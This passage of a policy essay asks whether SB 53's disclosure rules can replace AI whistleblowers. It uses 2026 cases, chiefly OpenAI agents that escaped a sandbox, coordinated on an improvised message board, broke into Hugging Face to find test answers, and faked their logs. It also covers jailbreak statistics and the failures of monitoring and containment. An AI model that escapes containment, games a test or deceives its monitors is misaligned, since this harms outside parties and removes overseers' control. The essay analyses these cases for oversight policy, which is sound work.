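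The strong view that good enough disclosure would make whistleblowers unnecessary is mostly implied rather than stated. Banerjee and colleagues come close to it when they prefer better mandatory disclosure to larger whistleblower bounties, but they are writing about investors and share prices. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the policy writer Dean Ball has called SB 53's lack of prescriptive rules arguably a strength, but he is objecting to detailed regulation and doesn't discuss whistleblowers. The premises behind the strong view are more common than the view itself, and each can be tested separately.

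### What the documents contain

The letter lists information that companies had and the public didn't: the capabilities and limitations of AI systems, the adequacy of protective measures, and the level of risk of different kinds of harm. The framework and model report that SB 53 requires cover much of this information, at least for catastrophic risk.

A system card can contain a lot of unflattering information. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on 5 February with a new model for writing software, reports that testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, techniques that get forbidden answers across a whole set of test requests. They found six complete and fourteen partial ones. In a separate exercise, testers found 132 cases in which OpenAI's automated filter failed to block something it should have. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, needed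 only about ten hours to build a jailbreak that worked on roughly 78% of the test requests when allowed up to 200 attempts at each.

In 2024, a leak of any of these results would probably have made the news. Here the company published them on launch day, so nobody had to risk a job to reveal them. SB 53 is not responsible for all of this, since OpenAI was publishing system cards before any law required them. But a law that makes the practice compulsory leaves potential whistleblowers with somewhat less to reveal.

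The premise is weaker on security. Saunders testified that during his three years at OpenAI there were "long periods of time" when he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. In the 2026 system card, OpenAI wrote that it protects model weights with access controls, monitoring, hardened infrastructure and limits on outgoing data. The passage refers to the weights behind ChatGPT agent, a product from July 2025, which suggests that OpenAI reused older text. Even if the passage is accurate, a company could have all those controls and still have gaps in them for months. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer secures unreleased weights, but such a description does not show when the controls failed.

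The published version is also shorter than the one employees can read. OpenAI describes the card's section on cyber safeguards as a public summary of an internal report, which includes details that could help attackers. Omitting those details is sensible, but it means that the public, unlike staff, can't judge whether the summary is fair.

### A company's account and an employee's

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published a 37-page account of how its models broke into Hugging Face the month before. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, published a 91-page analysis the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Saunders's claim about security at OpenAI is two sentences long, in a short statement. The table compares the three.

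| | OpenAI's technical report | Saunders's security claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basis | Company logs and an internal investigation | Personal knowledge from three years on the technical staff |
| Timing of events | A technical timeline | "Long periods of time", without dates |
| Outside checks | CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, validated key findings; METR and Redwood Research assessed the models' behaviour | None offered |
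| Notable gaps | The exact instructions that the agents received | Which vulnerabilities, when, and whether anyone used them |
| Publication | Five weeks after OpenAI acknowledged responsibility | After he had resigned |

A company can disclose far more than a whistleblower, and its disclosures are far easier to verify. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also disclosed a good deal against the company's own interest. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists several admissions, including that staff saw early warnings and failed to act on them, and that training may have rewarded some of the behaviour behind the attack. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the failure was as much one of alignment (getting models to act as their developers intend) as of security. An engineer on the evaluation team might have known about the early warnings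 but not what happened in training, and the opposite might be true of someone on the training team. METR and Redwood Research also received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity, including the models' written reasoning, which is more material than most employees could hand over or most newspapers could analyse.

However, OpenAI's report shows what a company can disclose, while the premise depends on what the law makes it disclose. SB 53 did not cover the breach, and California requires very little detail even for incidents the law covers. OpenAI wrote its report after Hugging Face had made the break-in public and several state attorneys general had started asking questions. Without that attention, a company could satisfy the statute with a one-paragraph report.

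OpenAI also chose what the outside analysts would examine. According to Forlini, it asked METR and Redwood Research to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, although the activity that led to the breach began in May. The company did not publish the specific prompt that its researchers gave the agents, and it did not respond when she asked about it. A single employee could fill that gap with one document. A leak can be less complete than the company's account and still be useful if it contains what the company left out.

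### What speaking costs

The premise about what whistleblowers stand to lose is the easiest of the four to accept. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, another signatory of the 2024 letter, put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise OpenAI. The company backed down after press coverage. Six of the letter's thirteen signatories withheld their names. If speaking out puts that much at risk, the people who do it will be those who can bear the loss, and they may not be the ones who know the most.

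But the harm whistleblowers suffer supports two policies equally well. A legislature could require more disclosure so that fewer people have to blow the whistle, or it could reduce the harm to those who do. Sayidali and colleagues favor the second policy and want Congress to protect AI employees who report a substantial and specific danger even when nobody has broken a law. The harm is a reason not to rely on insiders alone, but it doesn't show that they have little to add.

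### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The case for outside checking rests on the response to the GPT-5.3-Codex launch. Within days, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, compared two documents that OpenAI itself had published and accused the company of breaking SB 53.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, and lists the safeguards that OpenAI will require for each. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The safeguards include protections against misalignment when the company uses the model on a large scale internally, which are meant to stop a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work.

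The other document was the system card. OpenAI wrote in its introduction that it was treating the model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, "activating the associated safeguards". Much later in the card, it explained that it had been monitoring its own internal use of such models for five months, but asynchronously, so the monitoring did not prevent harm "in the way that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report" on internal deployment. The Midas Project concluded that OpenAI had released a High model without a safeguard its own framework required.

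OpenAI argued that the framework did not require it. In a note in the system card, the company said it had "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as those in a cyberattack, without human direction. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

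The framework's text gives OpenAI's reading limited support. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the entry for High cyber capability, but in the column that describes the risk. The column that lists the required safeguards has no such condition. A separate table suggests a misalignment safeguards report as a response to long-range autonomy, which fits OpenAI's reading. Yet the entry requires the report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Two other outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher, who was writing for the Midas Project, which had taken one side in the dispute.

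Even if OpenAI is right about the wording, its defence works only if the model lacks long-range autonomy. OpenAI said the model lacked it, based on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement, but conceded in the system card that it had no robust evaluation of the ability. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

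The system card contains further evidence for both sides. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw GPT-5.3-Codex still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours and more than 50 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model processes). OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, warned that the model's gains in sabotage ability might weaken safety arguments that rely on a model being unable to do harm. But the model solved none of the security firm Irregular's challenges in planning and carrying out multi-stage cyber operations.

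Nolan reported that the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public ruling seems to have followed. In July 2026 Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, still described the matter as a disagreement between his group and the company. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model is released, so even a quick outside check comes afterward.

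Still, outsiders made this allegation without a leak, and the most damaging evidence was OpenAI's own sentence about its monitoring. SB 53 excuses statements made in good faith, so an insider might now matter for the narrower question of how staff read the framework before the dispute began, which only people who worked on the launch know.

### Other comparisons by outsiders

The Midas Project has checked other companies in the same way. Gallagher's examples show that some contradictions are much easier to see from outside than others.

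The clearest example concerns xAI. In August 2025 the company published a framework that barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a MASK score of 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher disputes this because loss of control may be a greater danger in a model that acts on its own, but no one needs inside knowledge to interpret the numbers.

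Google's case is harder to settle. In its framework, Google promises new safety evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think was running on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had conducted further evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on a new model. She may be right, but the public evidence is limited to the jump in score and the timing of the release, whereas an engineer at Google would have known which model it was.

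Readers may find no contradiction in Anthropic's case. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, with tiers of risk but no binding measures attached to them. Readers can compare the two documents and criticise the choice, but they can't catch Anthropic breaking a promise that it left out of the legal document.

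### The "Critical" threshold

In July 2026, outsiders tried to apply OpenAI's framework to the Hugging Face breach, using the short public account that OpenAI (2026) had posted on 21 July. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, reports that four days later several of them argued that the models involved might have reached Critical, the higher of the two levels.

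The question mattered because OpenAI had promised in its Preparedness Framework to "halt further development" once a model reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can find and build working exploits of every severity for previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

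Calvin thought the unreleased model looked "awfully like" it had met the criteria. Johnston agreed on a plain reading of the criteria, since the models had worked independently over a weekend and chained several unknown flaws together. But he saw room for doubt, because the framework refers to exploits "of all severity levels" and the breach might not have involved the most severe kind, such as a flaw that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the attack did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

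OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the level but promised a technical report. On 7 August, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been rated High. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models in the breach, but the post did not specifically mention the other, the unreleased prototype that was the main driver of the attack. *Preparing for Impact* (2026), a bulletin from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, reported in September that OpenAI had classified a later model, Astra, as its first to reach Critical. This implies that OpenAI did not rate the prototype Critical, but it does not explain why.

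The August post also shows what outsiders can and cannot learn by comparing a company's disclosures. OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra one day after reaching that conclusion and well before the model's release, so a leaker could hardly have revealed it sooner. In February the company had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it couldn't rule out High capability, so a careful reader might have expected it to treat Astra as Critical and halt development. OpenAI instead paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. The post leaves open whether OpenAI had already specified safeguards to a Critical standard, which would have lifted the requirement to halt.

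It is also unclear whether breaching this framework would break the law. In February Nolan described OpenAI's commitments as legally binding in California, but in July called the Preparedness Framework voluntary. SB 53 binds a large developer to the framework it publishes under the Act. If that is the Preparedness Framework, outsiders who find a contradiction have found a possible violation. If OpenAI complies through some other document, as Anthropic does, the contradiction may only embarrass the company.

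### Where disclosure replaces the insider

Outsiders can detect a broken promise without an insider's help when the company has published both the promise and the evidence that it was broken. An xAI employee who took the 50% limit and the 71.9% score to the Attorney General would have risked her job to report something anyone could look up. In the four-world test, whistleblower protection adds almost nothing to detection in such a case, because the duty to publish has already exposed the problem. The need for whistleblowers should fall further as the law requires companies to publish more of their promises and results.

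GPT-5.3-Codex is close to this kind of case. The promise and the shortfall were both public, and only the company's interpretation was in dispute. With Deep Think, outsiders had the promise and some circumstantial evidence. With the prototype that led the July attack, they had a definition of Critical and a brief description of what the model did, but not its test results or OpenAI's own assessment of its level. The model was not for release, so SB 53 did not require OpenAI to publish a model report on it. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company's Safety Advisory Group, its leadership and a committee of its board, all insiders, would have handled the question.

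## Safety facts that no disclosure rule covers

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to publish a model report on the prototype that led the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, or to file an incident report on the attack. The information those reports would have contained consists of out-of-scope facts, meaning safety-relevant facts that no disclosure rule requires a company to report. Stricter enforcement of the existing rules would not make companies disclose them.

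Some facts that no disclosure rule covers are about events that don't meet the legal definition of an incident. Others are about the company's own conduct, such as who heard a warning and what they did about it. The attack on Hugging Face produced both kinds.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In June and July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could hack. The models worked as agents, doing long tasks without a person directing each step. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. It had also confined them to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. Without being told to, the agents got out of the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. According to Pho's article for Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200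 agents found an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems, and 700 of them joined the attack.

Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July and said that an autonomous AI agent had carried it out. The public did not learn that the agent was OpenAI's until 21 July, when the company acknowledged its part. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face had detected the attack and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

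Even if SB 53 had covered the attack, the public would have learned nothing more from it. Incident reports are confidential, and OpenAI, which knew of the attack by 21 July, would have had until 5 August to file one. By then it had already published a short account. The duty to report would have mattered if OpenAI had preferred to say nothing, because it would still have had to tell the state.

### The four categories applied

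Soon after OpenAI's announcement, Arnold and Llerena (2026) compared the attack with SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. Three of the categories require kinds of actual harm that the attack did not cause.

The agents took private code and some internal data from Hugging Face. The category for stolen or altered weights does not apply because nobody was hurt.

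The damage was also far below the level at which a catastrophic risk counts as having materialized. Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited.

OpenAI lost control of the agents in the ordinary sense, since they left the environment meant to contain them and attacked a company uninvolved in the test. But the statute's loss-of-control category also requires a death or an injury.

The remaining category, deception of the developer, requires no harm. Arnold and Llerena break it into three conditions, all of which must hold.

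The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it was unclear whether the agents had done this. The agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, but they might just have used every available means of solving the task, and it was not publicly known whether they had tried to hide it. According to Mission Local's summary of METR's 26 August report, the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. A faked log misleads whoever reads it, so the case for deception is stronger now than when Arnold and Llerena wrote.

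The deception must also happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Arnold and Llerena think the attack arguably satisfies this, because OpenAI designed the test to draw out hacking skill in a closed environment and did not plan for an attack on a real company. KQED, however, reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The statute's wording favors Arnold and Llerena, since it excludes only tests that aim at the behavior in question. The boundary can still be hard to draw. In an April test that KQED describes, a researcher asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to escape from a closed environment and send word once it was out. The model did so, then worked out a way to reach the wider internet, which the researcher had not asked for.

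Finally, the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest condition to meet. They accept that a model able to hack on its own could do more harm, but say the same of most improvements in AI models, and they think this attack was far from causing mass injury or a billion-dollar loss. The opposite view is also reasonable. The definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evasion of the developer's control, and the agents did both. The damage was too small to meet the definition, but a model that can break into one company unaided is presumably more likely to cause a huge loss than a model that cannot. SB 53 does not define how large an increase in risk is material, so two companies could in good faith reach opposite conclusions about the same event.

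Arnold and Llerena mainly object that a company must decide whether its model deceived it, and what that implies for public safety, before it has to report anything. In many cases nobody can answer those questions without the information that a report would supply.

### The state's answer

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

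This was an official's statement at a hearing, not a court ruling, and the Attorney General has the power to sue for fines. The statement also came 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports, so the public did not yet know that the agents had faked their logs. When Mission Local asked again in September, a spokesperson for the office said the law was not meant to make "every cybersecurity incident" at an AI company reportable. That describes the law fairly, but it does not address whether the new evidence brought the attack within the deception category.

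Other developers whose agents break into another firm without hurting anyone can cite Snow's answer as a precedent for not disclosing the event. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, told the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Because incident reports are confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether companies have had no incidents to report or have decided not to report them.

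Three months later, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack. KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026) summarises the allegation that the agents escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face. California has therefore sued over an event that it treated as too minor for a compulsory report.

### Who revealed the incidents of 2026

Other incidents followed or came to light after the attack. In November, the governor's office referred to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). The table covers eight events at four developers. The dates for Anthropic come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The Wall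 Street Journal reported the break-ins by Google's Gemini models.

| Developer and event | When it happened | When it became public | Who revealed it first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic: Claude models broke into three outside organisations during tests | From April | 30 July | The company |
| OpenAI: agents hijacked a German website | May | 4 September | The press (Reuters) |
| Google: break-ins by Gemini models | May | September | The press (Wall Street Journal), before Google confirmed them |
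| OpenAI: a pre-release model escaped its sandbox and posted on GitHub, a code-sharing site | Before 20 July | 20 July | The company |
| OpenAI: the attack on Hugging Face | July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | The victim, then the company |
| OpenAI: access to other outside services, including that of a customer of Modal Labs | Around the time of the Hugging Face attack | 26 August | The company |
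| OpenAI: agents broke into part of OpenAI's own systems | 19 July | 26 August | The company |
| Meta: models hacked real systems during pre-release testing | Before release of the models | Weeks after the Hugging Face attack | The company |

Companies were the first to reveal five of the eight events, the press two, and a victim one. No evaluator or identified insider was the first to reveal any of them.

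The count supports the view that companies can do this job less strongly than it first appears, because all five company disclosures came after Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July. That includes Anthropic's, which concerned tests going back to April. Two of OpenAI's three came from a single document that it published under heavy public pressure. The disclosures show that companies will volunteer a good deal once the subject is in the news, but they are little evidence of what the companies would have done if Hugging Face had missed the attack.

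A victim can usually reveal only part of what happened. Hugging Face knew what had happened to its servers, but OpenAI had the information that tied the attack to an OpenAI test. Even partial disclosure depends on the victim noticing the incident and being willing to disclose it. Hugging Face did both quickly, and the public heard of the attack in the same month. The two events that the press revealed both happened in May and took about four months to become public.

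Neither press report counts as an insider disclosure here, because a reporter can learn about a hijacked website from its owner, technical records or investigators as well as from the developer's staff. If the reporters had sources inside the companies, the count understates what insiders contributed.

METR and Redwood Research added evidence about how the agents had behaved, though they revealed no new break-ins. They could gather this evidence only because OpenAI gave them access.

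The count of zero for insiders has two possible explanations, and the public record does not show which is right. Employees may have kept quiet, although some certainly knew. In May, for instance, OpenAI staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission. Or employees may have gone to the Attorney General, whose office would not have announced it.

The incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own systems is the most instructive of the eight because it had no outside victim. According to Axios, the agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement and two days before OpenAI acknowledged its role. If OpenAI had left the event out of its August report, the public could have learned of it only from someone who worked there or from an evaluator with access. In July, KQED asked how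 often models have gone rogue at companies that decided not to mention it, which can't be determined by counting the incidents that became public.

### What the company knew, and when

Events like these at least leave logs, but disclosure rules cover even less of what people at a company knew beforehand. In the short report that SB 53 requires, a company does not have to say whether anyone foresaw the incident.

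According to Axios's summary of OpenAI's technical report, in late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found agents accessing the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents using the board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. The attack on Hugging Face followed in July. OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

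This was a substantive admission that no law required. But the account attributes the June decision to on-call staff and does not make clear whether senior managers had heard about either warning. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that what OpenAI knew, and when, remained an open question.

The outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, could not settle the question because they had agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to assess how effective its safeguards had been, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and repaired the damage. According to Mission Local, OpenAI also limited them to 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July. Forlini gives a shorter window of 7 to 13 July, which would exclude the alert of 27 June. Both windows exclude the observations in May. Calvin thought their report was good but said it "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational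 failures".

The terms were public, and readers of the investigators' report could see what it left out. But an evaluator who depends on the company for access may have little choice but to accept such terms. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

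### Earlier warnings inside OpenAI

Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that people at the company had already discussed what would happen when models became good enough to cheat their way through the infrastructure they run on. Herbert-Voss said the difficulty of defending against this was one reason for leaving to start a security company.

Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (4 November 2026) reports that employees had raised security concerns even before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to five people familiar with the matter. The employees took these concerns to top leaders and the board, and some came away believing that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. They argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive technical information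 relatively easily, and that anyone at OpenAI with access to its code could see the details behind many projects.

Reuters reported this story after OpenAI disclosed in October that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. Federal prosecutors charged a man who was an OpenAI engineer at the time with planting it. Several former employees were not surprised when told of the discovery.

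OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, replied that the company is among the world's most targeted organisations and invests heavily in protecting itself against insiders, criminals and states. She said its recent actions showed the security programme "doing its job". Two of Reuters' sources agreed that the company had begun to change, and one said a senior executive had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August.

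Most of these complaints concern people stealing secrets, not models escaping a test. The allegation closest to the July attack appears in a Chinese account of the same report, IT之家's *OpenAI 高管会议室发现“窃听”设备后，知情人士称员工多年不断反映安全漏洞*. Three people familiar with OpenAI's workings said that its internal tools, including the sandboxes in which researchers stress-tested new models, had lacked regular security reviews, and that employees often modified the tools without testing the changes for security. OpenAI answered that it regularly reviews its internal tools under Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, who joined in October 2024. Both accounts could be true of different years. Dated review records would show which one describes the sandbox that failed in July, but no rule requires OpenAI to release them.

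Reuters describes its five sources only as people familiar with the matter, so their account may not be an insider disclosure. The warnings they describe were insider disclosures, because employees were passing safety information to managers and directors. Saunders testified under his own name in 2024, and his testimony supports the older part of the account. Neither his testimony nor the Reuters account shows that anyone warned management about the specific weakness the agents used.

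SB 53's internal reporting channel might not have helped, because it takes reports to officers and directors, and according to Reuters the leaders and the board had already heard the concerns. Nothing in the Act requires the company to pass such warnings on to the state.

An older case shows how long such facts can stay inside a company. In early 2023 a hacker broke into an online forum used by OpenAI's employees and took details about the design of its technology. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, reports that executives told the staff in April 2023 and also informed the board. They did not tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and they did not tell law enforcement because they did not believe the hacker had links to a foreign government. The public found out in July 2024, when anonymous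 sources told The New York Times. Jackson does not identify those sources, but the information most likely came from someone inside the company, since OpenAI had told only its staff and board.

Even today, no disclosure rule would cover the same theft, because the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models and nobody was injured. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a technical manager, said that OpenAI fired him after he took security concerns to the board. The company denied this and disputed his description of its security.

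### What OpenAI asked California to change

One reply is that the duties are too narrow and legislators should widen them. OpenAI said something similar on 22 August 2026. It had opposed SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and in August 2025 it wrote to Newsom about the costs of fragmented regulation. Diario TI points out that the letter did not mention SB 53 by name, so the 2026 statement was more a change of emphasis than the reversal some reports described.

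OpenAI's request, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, is narrower than a call for wider reporting. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models under training or evaluation for "potential serious incidents", defined as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger protections to prevent models from getting around a developer's internal controls.

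Monitoring gives the company information, but the state and the public learn nothing more unless the company has a duty to report it. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and the staff who saw it let the test continue.

The definition of a serious incident would also exclude several events in the table. It fits the attack on Hugging Face and perhaps the break-ins at Anthropic's three victims. It would not cover the break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which involved no third party, nor would it cover the model's GitHub post unless that post involved someone else's confidential information. Coverage of the hijacked German website would depend on whether the agents saw anything private.

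### What California has proposed since

On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways to expand the list of reportable events to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends widening incident reporting, cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

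The report also proposes independent testers. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed organisations would assess developers continuously and give regulators unredacted findings. CalMatters adds that the state might assign the testers itself, so developers would no longer choose who examines them. That would address the problem with the METR and Redwood inquiry more directly than a longer list of incidents would, because OpenAI could not set the questions.

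None of this was law by 2 December 2026. Unfinished bills lapsed when the legislative session ended on 30 November. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reported that four lawmakers had drafted new bills, and that Newsom planned an order to let agencies prepare for them before they passed. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised "full incident reporting" but has not said which incidents that includes. The new legislature was due to meet briefly on 7 December and then break until 4 January. In KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026), the legislative expert Chris Micheli thought a special session before then was unlikely. The threshold that Snow applied in August still stood.

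State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". Both claims can be true, but updating the law after an incident can't compel a report on that incident.

### How far a wider duty could reach

Arnold and Llerena offer the most developed design for a wider duty. It would cover thefts of weights and losses of control, even without harm. Companies would report information likely to change what the government or public understands about the risks, including unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and security failures. Reporting would not depend on terms like "loss of control", since a company can always argue about whether it really lost control. Reports would be brief, and many could be filed periodically. During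 an emergency, a company could send a simple notice and give the details later.

They also see that a wider duty could backfire, because a company that has to report only what its own risk assessments find has a reason to assess less carefully or not at all. They would set minimum requirements for the assessments to remove that incentive, which OpenAI's proposed monitoring duty would also reduce. Monitoring and reporting duties would work better together than either would alone, since a company that had to monitor its tests but not report the results could withhold what it learned.

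Their list of unanswered questions about the July attack shows how much information a good reporting form could collect. The questions cover how secure the sandbox was, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how quickly OpenAI detected the breach and warned those affected, and whether it had seen similar incidents before. Most of the answers are in logs and records. OpenAI published several of them in August, including the earlier warnings, but never released the specific prompt. A legal duty could require it to disclose the remaining answers.

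The next table sorts the facts from this section by what a wider reporting duty would achieve. This duty would require companies to report any loss of control, whether or not it caused harm, and any earlier signs they had of it.

| Fact | Under SB 53 | Under a wider duty | What might still need an insider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The attack on Hugging Face | Not reportable, according to the state | Reportable | Whether the company's account is complete |
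| The break-in to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July | Not reportable | Reportable if the rule covers a developer's own network | That it happened at all, if the company leaves it out |
| Agents reaching the internet in May | Not reportable | Reportable if the rule covers near misses | Whether staff played it down to avoid a report |
| The decision on 27 June not to stop the test | Not reportable | Reportable as an earlier sign | Who knew, what they discussed and why they went on |
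| Employees' complaints about security since 2022 | Not reportable | Mostly out of reach, because they concern no particular incident | What the employees said and how managers replied |

A legislature could try to cover the last two rows by requiring companies to disclose every internal safety warning and how they responded to it. But each company would then be summarizing complaints against itself. Employees who knew that what they said might go to a regulator could also become more guarded with their managers, which would weaken the easiest way for a company to learn of its own mistakes.

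Investigators can obtain some of this information without anyone volunteering it. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, other states told it to preserve documents, and California's lawsuit may force it to hand over records. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have investigative powers for the same reason, since officials often can't know which details they need until after a serious event. These powers work best on a known event, because officials won't issue a subpoena about a break-in that only the company has noticed. The state investigations began after Hugging Face had made the attack public, and members of Congress who asked for key records had little success.

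An insider can help in such a case without understanding the whole incident or handing over a thousand transcripts. It may be enough to tell an official that an alert went off on a certain date and that a particular manager saw it, because the official can then demand the documents. Under the present rules, she would have to know that such a fact was worth reporting even though her employer had no duty to disclose it.

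## Required disclosures that are false, incomplete or never made

A required disclosure is defective if it is false, misleading, incomplete or never made. An employee who knows the facts can show that a disclosure is defective, which is the basis for treating whistleblowers as a backstop, a measure valued mainly for catching the failures of another. A company that gains from a false report has little reason to file a true one unless someone can detect the falsehood, so the effectiveness of a duty to disclose depends on the chance that someone will notice a defect. Outsiders can notice some defects by reading, but others are visible only to people who work on the models, or to an inspector with the same access.

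### Who could notice

| Defect | Example | Who could notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing public document | A large developer releases a model without a model report | Anyone who knows that the law covers the company |
| Contradiction between public documents | The monitoring in a model report falls short of what the framework promises | A careful outside reader |
| Tests on the wrong model version | The company tests a model in April and releases a retrained one in June | Staff who ran the tests or did the retraining |
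| Result left out | A report covers nine tests out of ten | Staff who saw the tenth result |
| Framework step skipped | Nobody reviews the safeguards before staff start using a model widely | Staff responsible for the review |
| Incident classed below the reporting line | The company decides that a model's deception did not raise the risk "materially" | Staff who investigated the event |
| False confidential filing | A summary sent to the state describes a test that nobody ran | Staff who know both the filing and the facts, or an inspector |

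Even a missing document can be hard to spot. California keeps no register of covered developers, so an outsider who finds no framework on a company's website may not know whether the company had to publish one. The Office of Emergency Services could notice that a confidential quarterly summary hasn't arrived, although developers may set their own reasonable schedule. It can't tell that an incident report is missing if it doesn't know about the incident.

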